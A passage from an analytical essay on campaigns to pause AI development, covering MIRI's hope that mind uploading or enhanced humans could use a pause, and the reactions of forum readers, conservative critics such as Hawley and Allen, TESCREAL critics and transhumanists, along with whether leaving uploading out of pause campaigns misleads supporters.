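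These groups do support one another. The Future of Life Institute, which condemns altering humanity, funds PauseAI. In 2025, PauseAI organised events to promote a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend altering humanity. One would expect this support if the groups agree that AI should stop and disagree about what humans should become, though it looks suspicious if one assumes that allies must share a final aim.

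## How allies, critics and transhumanists have reacted

Some people know that MIRI's leaders want enhanced humans and dislike the idea, but still want to stop AI development. They include readers of MIRI's 2024 update and one of the harshest critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Forum threads, speeches and articles can't show how common these reactions are, because the people who spoke up volunteered their opinions and most already had strong views on AI.

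### Replies to MIRI's update

MIRI also posted its January 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. One reader noticed the footnote about uploading and questioned whether, if smarter humans were the best hope for alignment, it was better to put extra effort into a halt than to work on uploading directly.

The reader thought of two possible answers. Uploading might be hopeless in the time left before AGI, or AI models built just before a pause might speed up uploading research enough to be worth waiting for. Someone who wants uploads therefore has a reason to let AI improve until it is as useful to neuroscience as it can safely be. This conflicts with the safety rationale, which gives no reason to delay a pause. The reader saw this difficulty and asked where the best stopping point would be, and whether developers could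 make AI superhuman at neuroscience alone.

The reader still wanted people to start building the field of uploading research immediately. A pause might be short or fragile, and researchers could waste it if they had to start from nothing.

Most replies opposed relying on uploading. One commenter thought uploading was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. The commenter added that embryo selection could probably produce much smarter people within a century or two, but that even they would think a million times more slowly than machines. The commenter preferred to pause AI, regulate it heavily and make people ashamed to build it.

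Another commenter thought uploads would be dangerous too. Even the kindest person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone else by accident, perhaps in a physics experiment. Someone suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them slowly, so that none got far ahead of the others. The commenter replied that the uploads would all still be smarter than the people trying to control them.

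A defender of uploads argued that much more intelligent minds should also be better at avoiding mistakes. If even they would probably fail, the defender said, then alignment was hopeless and a temporary pause would only delay the disaster. The critic, who distrusted uploads, agreed and concluded that the pause should be indefinite, or at least last until the whole world had accepted whatever risk remained.

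One commenter objected to the aim itself, saying that people should accept that they are animals who will not live forever and deliberately let technology stagnate. Someone else replied that there was a huge middle ground, because a moratorium on AGI could still leave people free to work on extending life, settling space and much else.

None of these three critics of uploading opposed a halt. The two people who ranked the options both put a moratorium first, uploads second and superintelligence built by present methods last. The main dissenter on the halt objected instead that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

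Most of these readers already feared AI, so the thread can't show what voters with weaker reasons for supporting a pause would do. It does suggest that uploading is controversial even among people used to strange ideas. Enhancement in general may be more popular with them. tsvibt reports that almost everyone whose thinking on existential risk seemed at all trustworthy favoured amplifying human intelligence, though people tend to trust those who agree with them.

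A few people have imagined a pause that never leads to uploading. In a separate post on the forum, H.F. described a world where humans remain the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, AGI is banned or never developed, and uploading is impossible or nobody pursues it. By January 2024, H.F. no longer thought it was realistic to stop technological progress permanently and had begun to doubt that even a long pause was feasible. H.F. did not report any new enthusiasm for uploading.

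### Conservatives who oppose transhumanism

Transhumanism is a main reason some American conservatives distrust AI. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, devoted a speech at the National Conservatism Conference to the subject. He compared Silicon Valley's leaders to Gilgamesh, the mythical king who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent. He said the vision behind the race for superintelligence is of a day when humans no longer have bodies and "live infinitely in the cloud". He evidently meant uploading, though he didn't use the word.

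His objection is partly religious. He believes that humans are creatures, not gods, and that their dignity is tied to their frailty. He also sees transhumanism as a project for the elite. Farmers, assembly-line workers and builders make their living with their bodies, so he thinks a world made of silicon would have no place for them. He warned of a caste system in which genetically modified "perfect" humans rule over "imperfect" ones.

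Hawley's fear of rule by a superior few is a problem for campaigners who hope genetic enhancement will be easier to defend than uploading. He could see Yudkowsky and Soares's team of engineered geniuses as such a group, however carefully its members were chosen.

Hawley wanted the law to reserve most jobs for humans, give people property rights in their data, protect children from harmful chatbots and let states regulate AI. He also wanted the government to inspect frontier systems, but he did not ask for a pause. *ICYMI* (2025), a press summary of the speech from Senator Hawley's office, kept the attack on transhumanism but left out Gilgamesh and the cloud, and put the threat to "the Working Man" in the headline.

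Hawley's speech assumes that transhumanists want AI as soon as possible, but supporters of the upload rationale want to delay it. A voter who agreed with Hawley might support a halt because they saw it as a defeat for transhumanism, then be dismayed to learn that some of the halt's advocates hoped it would lead to mind uploading.

Other speakers at the conference also denounced transhumanism, according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. But a writer in The American Conservative thought it was silly to treat transhumanism as conservatism's main enemy, and called it a fringe notion that conservatives imagine to be bigger than it is. If most conservative voters agree, they may find uploading odd but not threatening.

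Some people worried about extinction are willing to work with Hawley anyway. When somebody posted his speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, the only commenter thought alliances with people like him could help slow reckless AGI development, even if Hawley was less familiar with extinction risk.

#### Joe Allen and Humans First

Joe Allen has gone from attacking transhumanism to campaigning on AI. He wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book about what he calls transhumanism's war against humanity. A passage quoted in Academy of Ideas' *The Darkside of AI* (2025) describes transhumanism as a great merger of humankind with machines. In an interview covered by The Blaze, Allen defined transhumanism as a quest to use science and technology "to go beyond the human". That definition would include uploading, embryo selection for intelligence and perhaps much of what Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

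According to Spitfire News, Allen discussed transhumanism with Steve Bannon on Bannon's *War Room* podcast for five years before leaving the show, and is now an organiser for Humans First. The group wants technology to serve humans, not replace them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the group organised a letter in which more than 60 allies of President Trump urged him to have AI vetted before release. Bannon told Axios that the letter called for mandatory testing and government approval. This is much less than a pause, but the government could block a dangerous system by refusing approval.

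Opponents of Humans First have already accused it of hiding its real purpose. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack from the right, describes the group as a front for effective altruists. It alleges that two people from the Center for AI Safety set up the group, and cites reporting that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, invited Allen to the meetings that led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The article alleges that the group's secret aim is censorship. It does not mention uploading or accuse the organisers of transhumanism.

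The upload rationale would have been an obvious way to attack a group that includes Allen. The writer may not have known about it, or may have thought that censorship would anger readers more. Opponents can accuse campaigners of a hidden purpose without mentioning uploading. The article even treats Bannon's and Glenn Beck's concerns about AI as plausibly genuine because both men have criticised transhumanism for years.

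The Superintelligence Statement doesn't mention uploading, so it doesn't show what Bannon, Beck or its religious signatories think of the idea. Hawley and Allen weren't responding to the upload rationale either. They would almost certainly reject it, but their remarks don't show whether they would also stop working with people who accept it.

### The charge of a hidden programme

The best-known version of the accusation that transhumanism is behind AI advocacy comes from the left. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement they criticise, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space in new forms, singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists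 care greatly about how present actions affect the distant future.

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that these ideologies drive much of the effort to build AGI, and traced them to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's institute DAIR, presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, cautions that not everyone linked to these ideologies believes all of them, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

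The paper is mainly about why people build AGI, so it doesn't show why others want to stop. Torres made that case in October 2025 in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence once it is safe, as MIRI's 2024 footnote states.
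2. They hope it will bring about a future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement.
3. They count those minds as part of humanity, so they wouldn't call it extinction if our species died out after creating them.
4. Readers who see the words "human extinction" therefore think the two men care about something they don't.

The first step is well supported. Torres contrasts the footnote with the book's point that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, and argues that ordinary readers will take the title to mean "never", as many probably will.

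The evidence for the third step comes from Yudkowsky's public remarks. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only by one that wasn't better. In another exchange, he said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life. He added that this isn't the choice people face.

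Elsewhere Yudkowsky imagined a happy future as "beings of light" in a computing fabric powered by the sun, and wondered about clearing humans off the Earth and keeping it as a park. Torres takes this as a plan to get rid of our species. But Yudkowsky was thinking aloud, and in the same conversation he saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. The remarks are better evidence that he would welcome posthuman successors than that he wants to eliminate anyone.

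Even if Torres is right, the warning can still be sincere. An uncontrolled superintelligence would kill the people alive today, whichever meaning of "extinction" is used. Someone who wants digital descendants has as much reason to fear an AI that would leave none as someone who wants humans to stay as they are.

In the review, Torres mentions uploading as part of the utopia that superintelligence would bring, whereas MIRI mentions it in the footnote on the upload rationale as a way to get researchers who could make superintelligence safe. A reader could reject the utopia and still accept uploads as researchers.

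Torres thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and doubts that anybody could control a system that constantly rewrites itself. The review therefore ends by calling for a permanent ban. Torres believes the worst about Yudkowsky and Soares's motives, yet wants AI stopped for longer than they do. Torres is the clearest case of someone who rejects the transhumanist aim but still wants AI stopped, though few voters will have thought about the subject as much.

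#### Replies to the charge

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. For example, Yudkowsky wants to pause AI indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, but both believe that human minds aren't unique and that descendants of human intelligence should spread across the stars.

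But Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone who takes part. Effective altruists often worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. This objection is important against the claim that Yudkowsky's hopes explain the whole pause campaign, but much less so against a charge about Yudkowsky alone.

Brennan also answers the suggestion of conspiracy by pointing out that all social movements raise money, advise people on how to talk to journalists, and avoid needless controversy, which are among the things Torres objects to. That is fair, but it leaves open whether uploading is a needless controversy or something supporters ought to know about.

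Voters who are put off by uploading may be just as put off by Torres's own position. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation and an end to economic growth. Brennan replies that half of all children used to die before the age of 15, and that many disabled people and premature babies survive only because of technology. People with very different hopes for the future want AI stopped, and a campaign that made nearly any of those hopes its purpose would lose some supporters.

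### Transhumanists for and against a pause

Transhumanists disagree about a pause as sharply as everyone else does. Many early warnings about extinction from AI came from people who wanted to transcend human limits. They had reason to worry, because extinction would make that impossible. Nick Bostrom, for example, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, published an influential paper on existential risks in 2002.

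Someone who cares about the very distant future can also accept a very long delay. If civilisation could last a billion years, a 40-year pause would use up 0.000004 per cent of that time, so it would be worth it if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than that. On this view, it hardly matters whether the pause ends with uploads in 2064 or with some other solution a century later.

Other transhumanists oppose a halt because they want superintelligence itself. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* attacks the Superintelligence Statement and describes creating superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty. Offering mind uploading instead would not address that objection. The article also calls the proposed ban laughable, because armed forces and companies have too much to gain from AI to give it up.

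#### The cost of waiting

Other opponents point to the people who would die during a pause. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from illness. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in five to ten years. If AI could do that, many millions more people would die for every year of delay.

In February 2026, Bostrom published a model of this choice from the point of view of people already alive. In its simplest version, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence would keep that person as healthy as a 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that building it now kills everyone, going ahead gives a longer expected life whenever

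(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent. Bostrom was exploring the argument and did not endorse speeding up AI as a policy.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the alternative is never getting superintelligence. If a ten-year pause made superintelligence safe, most people alive today would survive the pause and still get the long life. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause and much stronger against one that lasts until uploading works. About 2.4 billion people would die at the present rate between now and 2064, Sandberg's median date for brain emulation. A transhumanist who hopes to live to see the future might accept a pause for safety testing but reject one for uploading, even if they approve of uploading itself.

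The model is also based only on how long people live. Someone who cares about their children, or about people not yet born, may refuse a gamble that would lengthen their own life on average.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made the more philosophical objection that if AI replaced humans, civilisation might carry on with AI minds that mattered just as much morally. The usual argument about protecting the distant future would then fail, and the main question would be what is best for people alive now. By this reasoning, people who put the chance of extinction below about 15 per cent should, from a personal point of view, prefer faster progress. One reader replied that the writer had given no evidence for the very strong claim that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one.

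#### Preserving brains during a pause

Uploading can also be part of an answer to the objection about deaths. In 2026 a brain preservation researcher proposed that, as an alternative to gambling on AI, doctors preserve dying people's brains with chemicals and low temperatures, in the hope that these people could later be revived or uploaded. Someone who might be revived or uploaded has less reason to insist on superintelligence within their lifetime.

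In the researcher's surveys, doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a person preserved in this way could ever be revived. With this figure in Bostrom's simple model, and assuming revived people would also live for 1,400 years, expected life if we wait rises from 40 years to 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years. Going ahead then gives a longer expected life only if the chance of disaster is below about 72 per cent.

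That is still a very high threshold, and the 25 per cent is a guess about something nobody has done. The researcher also has a professional interest in the idea. But this example shows that uploading could make a pause more acceptable to people who oppose one because they don't want to die. There are probably few of them, and they would see uploading as a way to survive rather than to make AI safe.

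### Whether leaving out uploading is misleading

An aim can be missing from a campaign for three morally very different reasons: the speaker doesn't hold it, has published it but doesn't emphasise it, or conceals it.

The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI don't propose uploading, so they don't mislead anyone about their own aims by not mentioning it. Campaigners aren't responsible for everything their allies want. But it would be misleading to tell religious supporters that everyone in the campaign agrees with them about human nature.

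There is no good evidence that campaigners concealed a wish for uploading, either by denying it or by taking steps to stop people finding out. Torres relies on a footnote MIRI published and on conversations Yudkowsky held in public, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue openly for enhancement on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Readers of MIRI's 2024 update disagreed about how honest the organisation is, though their evidence was little better than anecdotal. One claimed, based on the votes on their own hostile comment, that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public communications as trusted them. Another replied that people usually think of MIRI as candid, whether or not they like it.

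MIRI's leaders are best described as having published the uploading reason for a pause without emphasising it. Whether this misleads people depends on what the campaign asks of them. Someone who signs a petition for a halt has not agreed to uploading and can vote against it later, so leaving uploading out of the petition seems acceptable.

Donating is different, because the money may fund work the donor objects to. Someone who gives to MIRI could reasonably want to know how its leaders think people should use the time a pause would provide.

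The length of the pause is a harder problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect to need smarter humans before AI can be made safe, so they probably have a halt of decades in mind. A voter who hears "until it is safe" may imagine a few years of testing, and would then be misled about how much she was agreeing to give up, even though every word was true. Campaigners could avoid this by saying that the halt may last for decades, whether or not they mention uploading.

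Torres makes a similar complaint about the book's title. A supporter who believes she is helping MIRI prevent superintelligence forever has misunderstood MIRI's position on the campaign's main subject. Failing to make that position clear seems a more serious omission than failing to mention uploading.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a stronger duty to mention enhancement when somebody asks what should happen during the halt. Omitting it from that answer would be much closer to concealment than omitting it from a short warning, which is a choice about emphasis.
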